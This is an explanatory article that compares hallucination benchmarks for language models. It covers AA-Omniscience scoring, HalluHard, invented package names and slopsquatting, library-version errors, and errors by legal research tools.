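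Other drafts had more than one possible answer. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law became one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was difficult.

The software questions are closer to a programmer's work than SimpleQA's questions are, but some are still trivia. One asks which version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, first accepted an empty list as the `domain` argument of a function that fits Laguerre polynomials. Hardly anyone needs to know that the answer is 1.5.0, and those who do can look it up. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on facts that first became public in 2025, so the original benchmark barely tested whether models knew about the latest changes.

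Having GPT-5 write the questions could bias the results for or against it. Jackson and colleagues warn that its wording may suit OpenAI's models. But if GPT-5 was also among the models used to check difficulty, the final set may contain too few of the questions it can answer, as happened to GPT-4o on SimpleDevQA. Either bias would mainly affect GPT-5's accuracy and seems less likely to explain why it guessed so much more often than Grok 4 on the questions it failed.

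### From four grades to one index

The prompt names the topic, asks for only the answer, and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model then grades the response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of a type of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that expresses uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted.

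A response that says the model doesn't know and then mentions two possible names also counts as not attempted, even if one name is right. SimpleQA's judge would mark some hedged responses like this incorrect, so rates of wrong answers on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions, the benchmark has three main scores:

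accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. A model that answers nearly every question correctly can therefore have a high rate and still make few mistakes overall. The index adds one point for a correct answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

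The index also follows from the other two scores. If *A* is the accuracy and *H* the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is *H* × (1 − *A*), and therefore

index = 100 × (*A* − *H* × (1 − *A*))

Grok 4's index is 100 × (0.39 − 0.64 × 0.61), which is almost exactly zero. GPT-5's is 100 × (0.39 − 0.81 × 0.61), or about −10. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index at launch, 4.8, although its accuracy was only 36%.

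Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the index, but point out that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer.

### The price of a wrong answer

The size of the deduction changes the ranking. The table applies three deductions to four models' launch results, using each model's published accuracy and hallucination rate, except for Claude 4.1 Opus, where it uses accuracy and the index. Figures are rounded.

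| Model | Right | Wrong | Half a point off | One point off | Three points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 19 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 5 | −6 | −50 |

With a half-point deduction, GPT-5 is nine points ahead of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model. With a one-point deduction, Haiku is ahead of GPT-5, and with a three-point deduction it is the best of the four models. The two swap places at a deduction of about 0.83 points, which is so close to the official deduction that a slightly different choice would have reversed their order.

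As with the alternative score for SimpleQA, the right deduction for a wrong answer depends on how much harm a mistake does, and an invented legal precedent can do lasting damage if it reaches a court. When each wrong answer loses three points, all four models score far below zero, so anyone for whom mistakes are that harmful should check the models' answers to questions this hard before relying on them.

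A model could adapt to the user's situation if the prompt specified the penalty for a wrong answer. With a deduction of *d* points, a guess raises the expected score when its chance of being right is above *d* / (1 + *d*). This threshold is one in three for a deduction of half a point, one in two for one point and three in four for three points. The benchmark's prompt states that wrong answers are worse than admissions of ignorance but not how much worse, so the threshold depends on the model. Some of the differences between models may come from how they interpret that instruction.

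A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that the answers a model does give are more trustworthy. Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, because it declined so often, which spared users many false answers. But of its answers that were clearly right or wrong, only 42% were right, compared with 44% for GPT-5, 50% for Grok 4 and 54% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

Haiku's caution is more useful in a system that can search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models suit such systems, because a model that can detect when it lacks an answer can pass the question to a search tool. A coding assistant that declined to answer a question about `pandas.concat` from memory and opened the documentation would be better than one that guessed.

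### Different leaders in different fields

At launch, models from three developers led in different fields. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper variant of Grok 4, ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but only sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people who need specialised knowledge should choose a model by its results in their field.

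That advice is sensible, but the leaders may differ only slightly. The three models that led in the six fields were also the top three overall, less than five points apart. If each field had about 1,000 questions, the margin of error for a model like Grok 4 would be five or six points either way in each field, so chance could decide which of the three came first in some of them. As with SimpleQA and CodeSimpleQA, the order seems least stable among models of similar strength.

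Grok 4 Fast moved nine places, which is better evidence of a real difference. But nine places in the middle of a ranking of 36 models might be a gap of only a few points.

Lawyers and programmers who picked the overall leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, would have had the best model for their field. Doctors would have done better with Grok 4, which led in health, though how much better depends on the size of its lead.

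### Knowledge and guessing change separately

Within days of the launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place by answering more questions correctly rather than by guessing less. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports an index of 13 and accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. These figures imply that it answered about 53% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 85%. That rate is worse than GPT-5's, but Gemini 3 Pro's index was more than 20 points higher.

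OpenAI later made progress mainly in reducing guessing. On the same benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points, so GPT-6 Astra gave little more than half as many wrong answers. A model can evidently learn to guess less without answering fewer questions correctly.

Model size doesn't explain these differences. Among models with downloadable weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were generally more accurate but not consistently less prone to guessing. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, scored better on AA-Omniscience than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it gave fewer wrong answers. General ability doesn't reliably predict these scores either. For example, gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's combined index of reasoning, coding and other skills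 but badly on AA-Omniscience because it guessed so often.

### Version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected questions that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so results can't be compared directly between versions. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, now grades the answers instead of one of Google's Gemini models.

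Shortly after the change, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points on the index, now called the net score. Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. That is 69% of the questions it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. Hallucination rates among leading models range from 4% to well over 50%, a much wider spread than in their accuracy. Google's models have changed the most, with the rate falling within a year from about 85% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% and 11% for newer models. The change in questions can hardly explain such a large drop, so a developer's reputation for guessing or caution can be out of date after one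 new model.

Comparing Gemini 4 Carbon with Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much the choice between knowledge and caution still matters. Carbon's published scores imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on 5%. Of its clearly right or wrong answers, about 93% were right, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 correctly answered about nine more questions in every 100. The two models are equally useful if a wrong answer does about half as much harm as a right one does good. Carbon is the better choice if wrong answers do more harm than that, and Fable 5.1 is better if they do less.

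Artificial Analysis's indices for particular professions weight knowledge and avoiding hallucination differently. According to the company, its legal index gives 35% of the weight to knowledge of law and 10% to not hallucinating, while its finance index gives 30% to business knowledge and 5% to not hallucinating. The engineering and economics indices have no separate component for hallucination. If Carbon and Fable 5.1 did as well in each field as they do overall, these components would put Carbon 2.5 points ahead in law and Fable 5.1 about three points ahead in engineering, with the two level in finance. None of the indices is for software development, so programmers have to choose their own weights.

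### What the charts of fields and languages leave out

Version 1.1 includes results for each of the six fields and, within software engineering, for each programming language. Artificial Analysis presents both as coloured grids, with green for the highest score in each field or language and red for the lowest. Readers can easily see whether a model that does well in law is also near the top in software, or whether it ranks higher in Python than in another language.

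The colours are scaled separately for each column, so they don't show how large the differences are. Green and red could be 80 points apart in one language and 8 in another. The colours also don't show which field is hardest. A model could have the same score in software and law but be green in software and red in law, if other models scored lower in software than in law.

The charts also combine knowledge and guessing. Suppose Alder gets 50 of 100 legal questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. On 100 software questions, it gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. Its net score is 30 in both fields, but its hallucination rate is 40% in law and 75% in software. A programmer who had learned to expect "I don't know" from Alder on legal questions would more often get a wrong answer instead on software questions.

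Small samples are also a problem for individual languages. The 3,000 questions average 500 per field. If software has that many and ten languages share them equally, each language has only 50. A model like Fable 5.1 would then have a margin of error of about 23 points either way in each language. A difference of one shade of green between two models is therefore no reason to prefer one of them for Python.

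The public sample from the original benchmark is too small to draw conclusions about individual fields. It had 600 questions, a tenth of the total, or about 100 per field and 14 per topic. With 100 questions, Grok 4's index has a margin of error of about 17 points, more than three times the distance between the top three models. Jackson and colleagues warn against using the sample for individual fields or topics. The sample works well for overall results. On version 1.1, the public and private questions gave 86 models almost the same net scores, with a correlation of 0.991.

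### Whether caution carries over

When a model's overall hallucination rate is very high or very low, that figure is enough to show that its tendency to guess or abstain extends to every field. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it didn't get right. If each field supplied a sixth of those questions and all the wrong answers were about software, its rate there would be 24%, which is still low. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers to 92% of the questions it didn't get right. Under the same assumption about field sizes, even if the other 8% were all in one field, its rate there would still be 52%.

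The same reasoning applies to the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. If Astra had stopped giving wrong answers in two of the six fields and had not changed in the others, its overall rate would have fallen by about 31 points. It fell by 41, so whatever OpenAI did to discourage guessing must have changed the model's behaviour in at least three fields.

We can infer much less about individual fields from an overall rate in the middle of the range. A model with a rate of 50% could guess half the time in every field or, quite plausibly, 35% of the time in law and 65% in software. It could even decline every time in three fields and guess every time in the other three, though that is unlikely. Many models have overall rates around 50%, so this variation matters to anyone choosing one of them.

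There is also some evidence that models that are cautious on trivia are cautious on professional questions too. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which declined most of the SimpleQA Verified questions in Epoch AI's tests, had two of the three lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience when it launched. Haiku was the more cautious of the two on both tests. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b rarely declined a question on SimpleQA and often guessed on AA-Omniscience.

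The main evidence that a model's tendency to decline questions does not carry over from general knowledge to programming is that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini must have declined far fewer questions on CodeSimpleQA than on SimpleQA Verified. A careful model should show some of this difference, since both models apparently knew more of the answers on CodeSimpleQA. The instructions may explain some of the rest. When Epoch AI asked models for their best guess, they declined almost no questions, whereas AA-Omniscience's instructions state that it is better to admit ignorance. A model that is cautious under that instruction may guess freely when a programmer asks a question without it.

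A model's strong tendency to guess or decline probably carries over between fields if the instructions stay the same, but the evidence doesn't show that moderate differences between models also carry over. A model that declines often may still decline the wrong questions, and models were overconfident on both SimpleQA and SimpleDevQA.

Comparing hallucination rates by field would directly test whether caution is a general habit. If it is, models should rank in nearly the same order by hallucination rate in all six fields. This test needs fewer questions than a comparison of net scores because the rates differ so much. On 100 software questions, a model with 39% accuracy has about 61 on which it can guess or decline, so its hallucination rate has a margin of error of about 12 points. That is too wide to separate 48% from 55% but narrow enough to show whether a model that usually declines in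 law usually guesses in software. For a newer model that gets 65% right, only 35 questions remain and the margin grows to about 17 points. Artificial Analysis could make the comparison far more precise by publishing the numbers of wrong and declined answers for each field in its full question set.

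## Factual errors in written code and long answers

Each question in AA-Omniscience, as in the trivia tests, tests one fact. A program written by a model contains dozens, including the names of packages and functions, the arguments each function accepts and what it returns. The model has to choose all of these itself, and a program has no natural place for "I don't know".

The table shows four ways this can go wrong in pandas. Here `a` and `b` are tables with rows numbered from 0.

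| Kind of error | Code | What is wrong | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package | `pip install pandas-pro` | There is no such package | Installation fails, unless someone has since registered the name |
| Invented function | `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` | The real function is `read_json`, with `lines=True` | Error when the program reaches the line |
| Real function used wrongly | `pandas.concat([a, b]).loc[0]`, to get the first row | Both tables have a row labelled 0 | The program runs and returns two rows |
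| Call from an older version | `a.append(b)` | pandas 2.0 removed the method | Works in pandas 1.5, error in 2.0 |

Invented arguments cause errors, as invented functions do. For example, Python's `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` fails because `json.loads` has no `ignore_comments` option. Outdated calls don't always fail, though. Since version 1.0, `pandas.concat` no longer sorts columns by default when the tables' columns don't match, so a program that relies on the old order still runs but may get its columns in a different order.

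A short-answer test can include a question about any one of these facts. But a model that correctly names `pandas.concat` may still misuse the resulting row labels later in the program, and only a test of whole programs would show the error.

### HalluHard

*HalluHard* tests long answers in law, research, medicine and coding. It has 950 opening questions, 200 on coding and 250 in each of the other domains. The legal questions come from earlier research and bar exams, and the medical ones from published guidelines. The research questions come from abstracts of scientific papers, half of which are rarely cited. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three answers.

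Outside coding, the model has to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge system extracts the claims, searches the web for the cited sources, reads them in full where it can, and checks whether each source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

Two people checked this judge on about 120 claims from research answers. Its decisions matched theirs 97% of the time on whether the source was real and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time on the same two questions. For law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% and 86%, respectively.

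The judge is also strict. It rejected one reference because the article ended on page 645 instead of 644, and it rejects any claim that its source only partly supports. A rate of 85% in medicine therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the medical claims were false.

The table gives the hallucination rates in per cent, sorted by the rate in coding.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
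| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 54.7 |
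| GLM-4.7 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| *With web search:* | | | | |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

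The coding column is different because the judge reads the whole response and marks it as a hallucination if it finds even one invented package, function or argument, or one false assumption about what a function does. Checking each call separately would not work, because a program can define its own functions, which a web search would not find.

This makes the coding rate depend on the length of the program, since each extra call could contain an error. The legal rates would be much higher if an answer counted as wrong whenever any of its claims failed. If 44.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's legal claims fail, errors are independent and each answer makes five claims, about 95% of its answers contain at least one failed claim. So the table can't show whether a model is more reliable in code than in law.

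The coding rates also have weaker support. *HalluHard* reports human checks of its judge for research and law, but the coding judge is a different system, GPT-5-mini with web search. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on finding invented names in Android code, and between a third and a half of the model's alarms were false. The model had no web search in that experiment, so it probably does better in *HalluHard*, though by an unknown amount. Some of *HalluHard*'s coding questions are also likely to prompt invented answers, such as a request for five Scala libraries that do one very specialised job.

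### Do models keep their order?

The entries rank in mostly the same order in coding as in the other domains. Across the 15 entries without web search, Kendall's tau between coding and the other domains is 0.71 for law, 0.62 for research and 0.51 for medicine. The same six entries have the six lowest rates in all four domains. The rankings in law, research and medicine agree more closely with one another (0.72 to 0.86), possibly because those domains share a judging method that coding doesn't use.

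As in the comparison of SimpleQA with CodeSimpleQA, the order is less stable among strong models. Among the top six, seven pairs of models rank in the same order in coding and medicine, and eight rank in the opposite order. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 11 points lower than GPT-5.2's in coding but 13 points higher in medicine. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning did 8 points better than GPT-5-mini in law but 20 points worse in coding. These reversals are too large to be due to chance, though the length of each model's programs could explain part of them.

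*HalluHard* has no trivia domain, but some of the models it tests were also tested on FACTS Parametric, the benchmark with the harmonica question. Claude Opus 4.5 scored far below Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on FACTS Parametric, but it had a lower hallucination rate than either in *HalluHard*'s coding domain. Its trivia score is probably lower partly because it declined questions, as other Claude models often do, but FACTS scores would still have been a poor guide to choosing among the three for coding.

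The rate also varies by programming language. GPT-5 without reasoning had a rate of 29% in Python and 62% in Elixir, a much less common language, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 20% and 23%. The gap between the two models was therefore 9 percentage points in Python and 39 in Elixir. These results fit the long-tail argument and suggest that models differ more on rarely discussed subjects than on popular ones.

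Models' caution on short questions seems to carry over poorly to long answers. In a side experiment, *HalluHard* tested the models on 350 short questions, some about obscure works and papers and some about made-up ones. The models declined to answer far more often than in long answers. They were also better at declining when the work or paper was made up than when it was real but obscure. Being able to decline questions about made-up things may not help much in code, where the model, not the user, introduces the fictitious package.

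### Invented packages

An invented package name is a security risk because anyone can register it. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone publishes malicious code under the invented name, and a programmer who follows the model's advice installs that code.

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name software packages that don't exist, using 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has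 disappeared, at least among leading models. The lowest rate has hardly changed since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo had 3.6%.

The questions have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, and the rates for new questions could be higher. The rates are also hard to measure. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates about a quarter higher, largely because they counted correct import statements as errors. For example, `import cv2` is the correct way to import the package named `opencv-python`.

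A model's rate of one kind of error can be a poor guide to its rate of others. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented packages of the five models, but its hallucination rate on coding in *HalluHard* was 62.5%, among the highest. These results are compatible because functions and arguments offer many more chances for mistakes than package names do. *HalluHard* also found more errors in function calls than in imports or installation commands. Haiku refused or failed to write code for only 1.3% of Churilov's prompts, although it had declined most of the trivia questions in Epoch AI's tests. The contrast is striking even considering that the programming questions were not selected for difficulty, which gave Haiku less reason to decline them.

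All five models invented the same 104 package names, and more than half of these were one character away from the name of a real package. Asking a second model to check the first one's package names would therefore miss some of the most dangerous invented names, because the second model may make the same mistake.

Attackers don't seem to be registering many of the package names that models invent. Of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented, 25 appeared on the public registries within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 package names that had previously been used for malware.

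### Functions that change between versions

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know which version of a library a function belongs to. It covers 29 versions of three Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, with about 124,000 questions of three types. In one, the model completes a function call in a real program that requires a particular version. In another, it names a function from a description. In the third, it recalls a function's signature, meaning the arguments it accepts and their default values.

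All 13 models did worse on functions that appeared, disappeared or changed between versions than on functions that stayed the same in every version. GPT-5.4 averaged 92.0 on the stable functions and 86.4 on the changing ones, while Qwen3.5 397B, the best open model in the study, averaged 80.2 and 68.9.

Of the 78 pairs of models, only GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 switched places between the two groups, and they were less than a point apart in both. This is evidence against the sceptics of transfer, who predicted that rankings would be less stable for recently changed software. However, all three libraries are very popular, so the prediction could still hold for obscure ones.

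Functions that change across library versions were harder for models in the newer versions. On PyTorch, GPT-5.1's deficit on these functions grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest. Early training cutoffs can't fully explain this, because GPT-5.5 still had a gap even though its training data run to December 2025, after every tested version was released. Cipollone and colleagues think the reason is that programmers had written less code with the newer versions by the time the models were trained. Extended reasoning raised scores but left most of the gap.

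Cipollone and colleagues found that telling a model which version the program uses had almost no effect on its accuracy in the code-completion task. For PyTorch functions that change between versions, adding the version changed accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With reasoning, the gains were between 1.7 and 2.8 points. Adding a description of the missing function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Programmers should therefore not expect much benefit from stating the version in a prompt.

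**Invented functions and wrong choices.** The benchmark records every function in every version, so its makers could sort wrong answers automatically. The table shows the results, as percentages of all answers, when models had to name a changing function from its description. A "wrong choice" is a real function other than the intended one.

| Model | PyTorch: wrong choice | PyTorch: invented | NumPy: wrong choice | NumPy: invented |
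|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4 | 37.5 | 20.2 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 28.1 | 13.0 | 8.1 |

Cipollone and colleagues' description of the errors as mostly confusion between real functions fits NumPy but not PyTorch, where most of these models invented functions more often than they chose the wrong one. The mix of errors differs so much between these two Python libraries that there is little reason to expect it to carry over from trivia to software. The mix also depends on the task. When GPT-5.1 completed calls in real PyTorch programs, it invented a function 16% of the time and chose a wrong one 15% of the time.

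In OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models, inventions have fallen much faster than wrong choices. GPT-5.4 invented PyTorch functions about a seventh as often as GPT-5.1, but made wrong choices at nearly the same rate. Google's models don't follow this pattern on PyTorch. Some wrong choices may be harmless, since the grading accepts only one function even where another would work. But the harmful ones are harder to notice than inventions, so as a model makes fewer errors, those that remain may be harder to find.

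Functions from the wrong version appeared in under 1% of answers in this task, but outdated arguments were much more common. When GPT-5.4 recalled the signatures of changed PyTorch functions, 6.4% of the arguments it listed belonged to another version and 6.8% had never existed in any version the researchers tracked. In actual programs, only 1.4% of arguments were outdated, probably because a model writing code can leave out arguments it is unsure of.

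### Documentation that contradicts what a model learned

Retrieval made a large difference on short software questions, but writing a program from documentation is harder than copying an answer from it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023. The models' training data was older than the changes, and for each change they had to write an example that used the new or changed function.

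With only a short description of the change, the models made some attempt to follow it in 75% of cases, and 43% of those examples ran. With the full documentation as well, they attempted it in 93% of cases and 66% of those examples ran, so they still produced a working example of the change only about six times in ten. Prompting them to reason first and then check their own code raised the share that ran to about 74%.

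Ashik and colleagues attribute these failures to a conflict between the documentation and what the models had learned, but their breakdown indicates that this explains only some of them. Of the 270 changes, 97 were entirely new functions, so the models had nothing to unlearn. With the best prompts, a model used only the old function in about 1% of all answers. Far more often, it adopted the change but passed the wrong arguments or misjudged what the function returned. Still, changes to existing functions were the hardest kind, with only 58% of examples running, as one would expect if earlier learning does interfere.

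All 11 models are small or old by current standards, and the strongest was GPT-4o mini. Newer models would almost certainly do better. However, the study counts a program as a success if it runs, even if it gives the wrong result.

The form of the documentation matters too. In *NOVELAPIBENCH*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model coding tasks that it could not solve unaided. It solved 43% when given the function's name and arguments, 67% when given examples of the function in use, and 71% when given all the material the researchers had. Adding the list of arguments to the examples raised the success rate from 61% to 71% for functions whose arguments had changed, but made almost no difference for entirely new functions.

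The model did worse when a search system picked the documentation from a large collection, even when the right function was among the results. The extra documentation may have interfered with its answers. This setup is closer to real use, where a coding assistant seldom receives only the page it needs.

### What compilers, tests and search catch

Programmers often say that these errors don't matter much because code that contains them won't run, which is a good argument when the error is an invented function. Tileria and colleagues built a simple checker that compares every name in a piece of Android code with the official documentation. They had two open models replace outdated calls in 51 pieces of code. The checker found 73% of the invented names in one model's code and 90% in the other's, with no false alarms. A compiler would find many of the invented names the checker missed.

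In the same experiment, such a checker would have missed the faulty replacements that contained no invented names, which were 6 of one model's 32 and 15 of the other's 36. These used real functions or constants in the wrong place. Comparing code with a correct solution is no substitute for running it, because one program with an invented name was 96% similar to the correct version by a standard measure.

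Checking that a package exists can give false reassurance. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names that small local models invented already existed on Python's public registry, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes, so installing them would succeed. Churilov's rates of 3.6% to 5.0% leave out such cases because they include only names that were unregistered when the model wrote them. Running tests afterwards doesn't help much either, since a malicious package can do its damage during installation.

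Tests can catch the misuse of a real function, but only if they check the behavior that the misuse affects. For example, `pandas.concat([a, b])` keeps the original row labels by default, so two rows can both be labeled 0. A test that counts the rows will pass, but one that looks up row 0 will reveal the duplicate label. Similarly, tests can catch an error caused by a default value that changed between versions only if they check behavior that depends on that value.

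Search could catch all four kinds of error if the model uses it. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool and 16,444 prompts that each stated the PyTorch version, but the model never searched. They argue that a model searches only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and that it detects none when it remembers an outdated function well. On *HalluHard*, search halved GPT-5.2's error rate on coding questions, from 32.2% to 15.8%, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, which reversed the ranking of the two models.

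These tests cover single answers, not agents that write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. Such agents probably remove most invented functions before anyone sees them. How many silent errors they leave is still unknown, and Cipollone and colleagues list the question as a subject for future work. A programmer can reduce the risk by telling the agent to read the documentation for the installed version before it writes anything, instead of letting it decide whether to do so.

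Checking that a cited source exists can catch errors in long prose answers, much as a compiler does in code. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a missing or wrongly cited source from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share of claims that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the two shares with search were 6.4% and 51.6%. A reader who only confirms that each cited paper exists would therefore miss most of the errors, as would a programmer who only confirms that each function exists.

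## What factuality tests in law, medicine and finance have found

Lawyers also encounter citations to real sources that don't support the claim. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate American legal research. In 2023, LexisNexis launched an AI research tool and promised "hallucination-free" citations. The citations generally linked to real documents, but the documents didn't always support the tool's answer.

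### Real cases and wrong law

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested one LexisNexis tool and two Thomson Reuters tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024. All three tools retrieve from collections of legal documents. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick ones the tools got wrong, and graded every answer by hand.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, didn't address the question or gave no source. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

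| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but only because it seldom gave a complete answer. GPT-4, which answered the same questions without looking up sources, hallucinated more often than any of the tools. But when they did answer, the two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI) were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a mistake.

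Some of the errors occur because a court decision's text stays in the database unchanged after a later court overrules it. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching cars as valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overruled it. This is similar to recommending the removed pandas method `DataFrame.append`, but the legal error doesn't trigger an error message.

The applicable law also depends on the jurisdiction, meaning the place and the court with authority over the matter, so a correct statement of one court's rule can be a wrong answer about another's. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described and cited a case about tax court deadlines. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

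The tools also cited real cases for the opposite of what the court had decided. For example, Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* as establishing that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money. The Supreme Court held in that case that receiving the collateral does not count as getting money back.

A general closed-book quiz doesn't measure how well a model reasons about cases or searches for them. It might ask when the court decided *Robers*, and a model could answer correctly without knowing what the case means. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinated answers, and poor search results contributed to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%.

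Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, so these rates don't show how often the tools fail in everyday use. Grading also required some judgement, and an independent grader agreed with the original grade on 85% of a sample of 48 answers. The products have changed since, so LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution. But about a third of the legal claims that newer models made with web search in *HalluHard* still failed its citation check.

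### Right answers for the wrong legal reasons

Newer legal systems often work as agents, which plan their own steps, search for statutes and check what they find. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. A judge model checked each agent's answer and the record of its steps for 27 kinds of error, 19 of them legal.

In one kind of error, an agent cites a source that doesn't exist, such as Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles. In another, it gets a deadline wrong, for example by giving the general time limit for civil claims as two years instead of three. The limit was two years until 2017, so a model could easily have learned the old figure from older texts. Looking up the article number would expose the invented source but not the outdated deadline.

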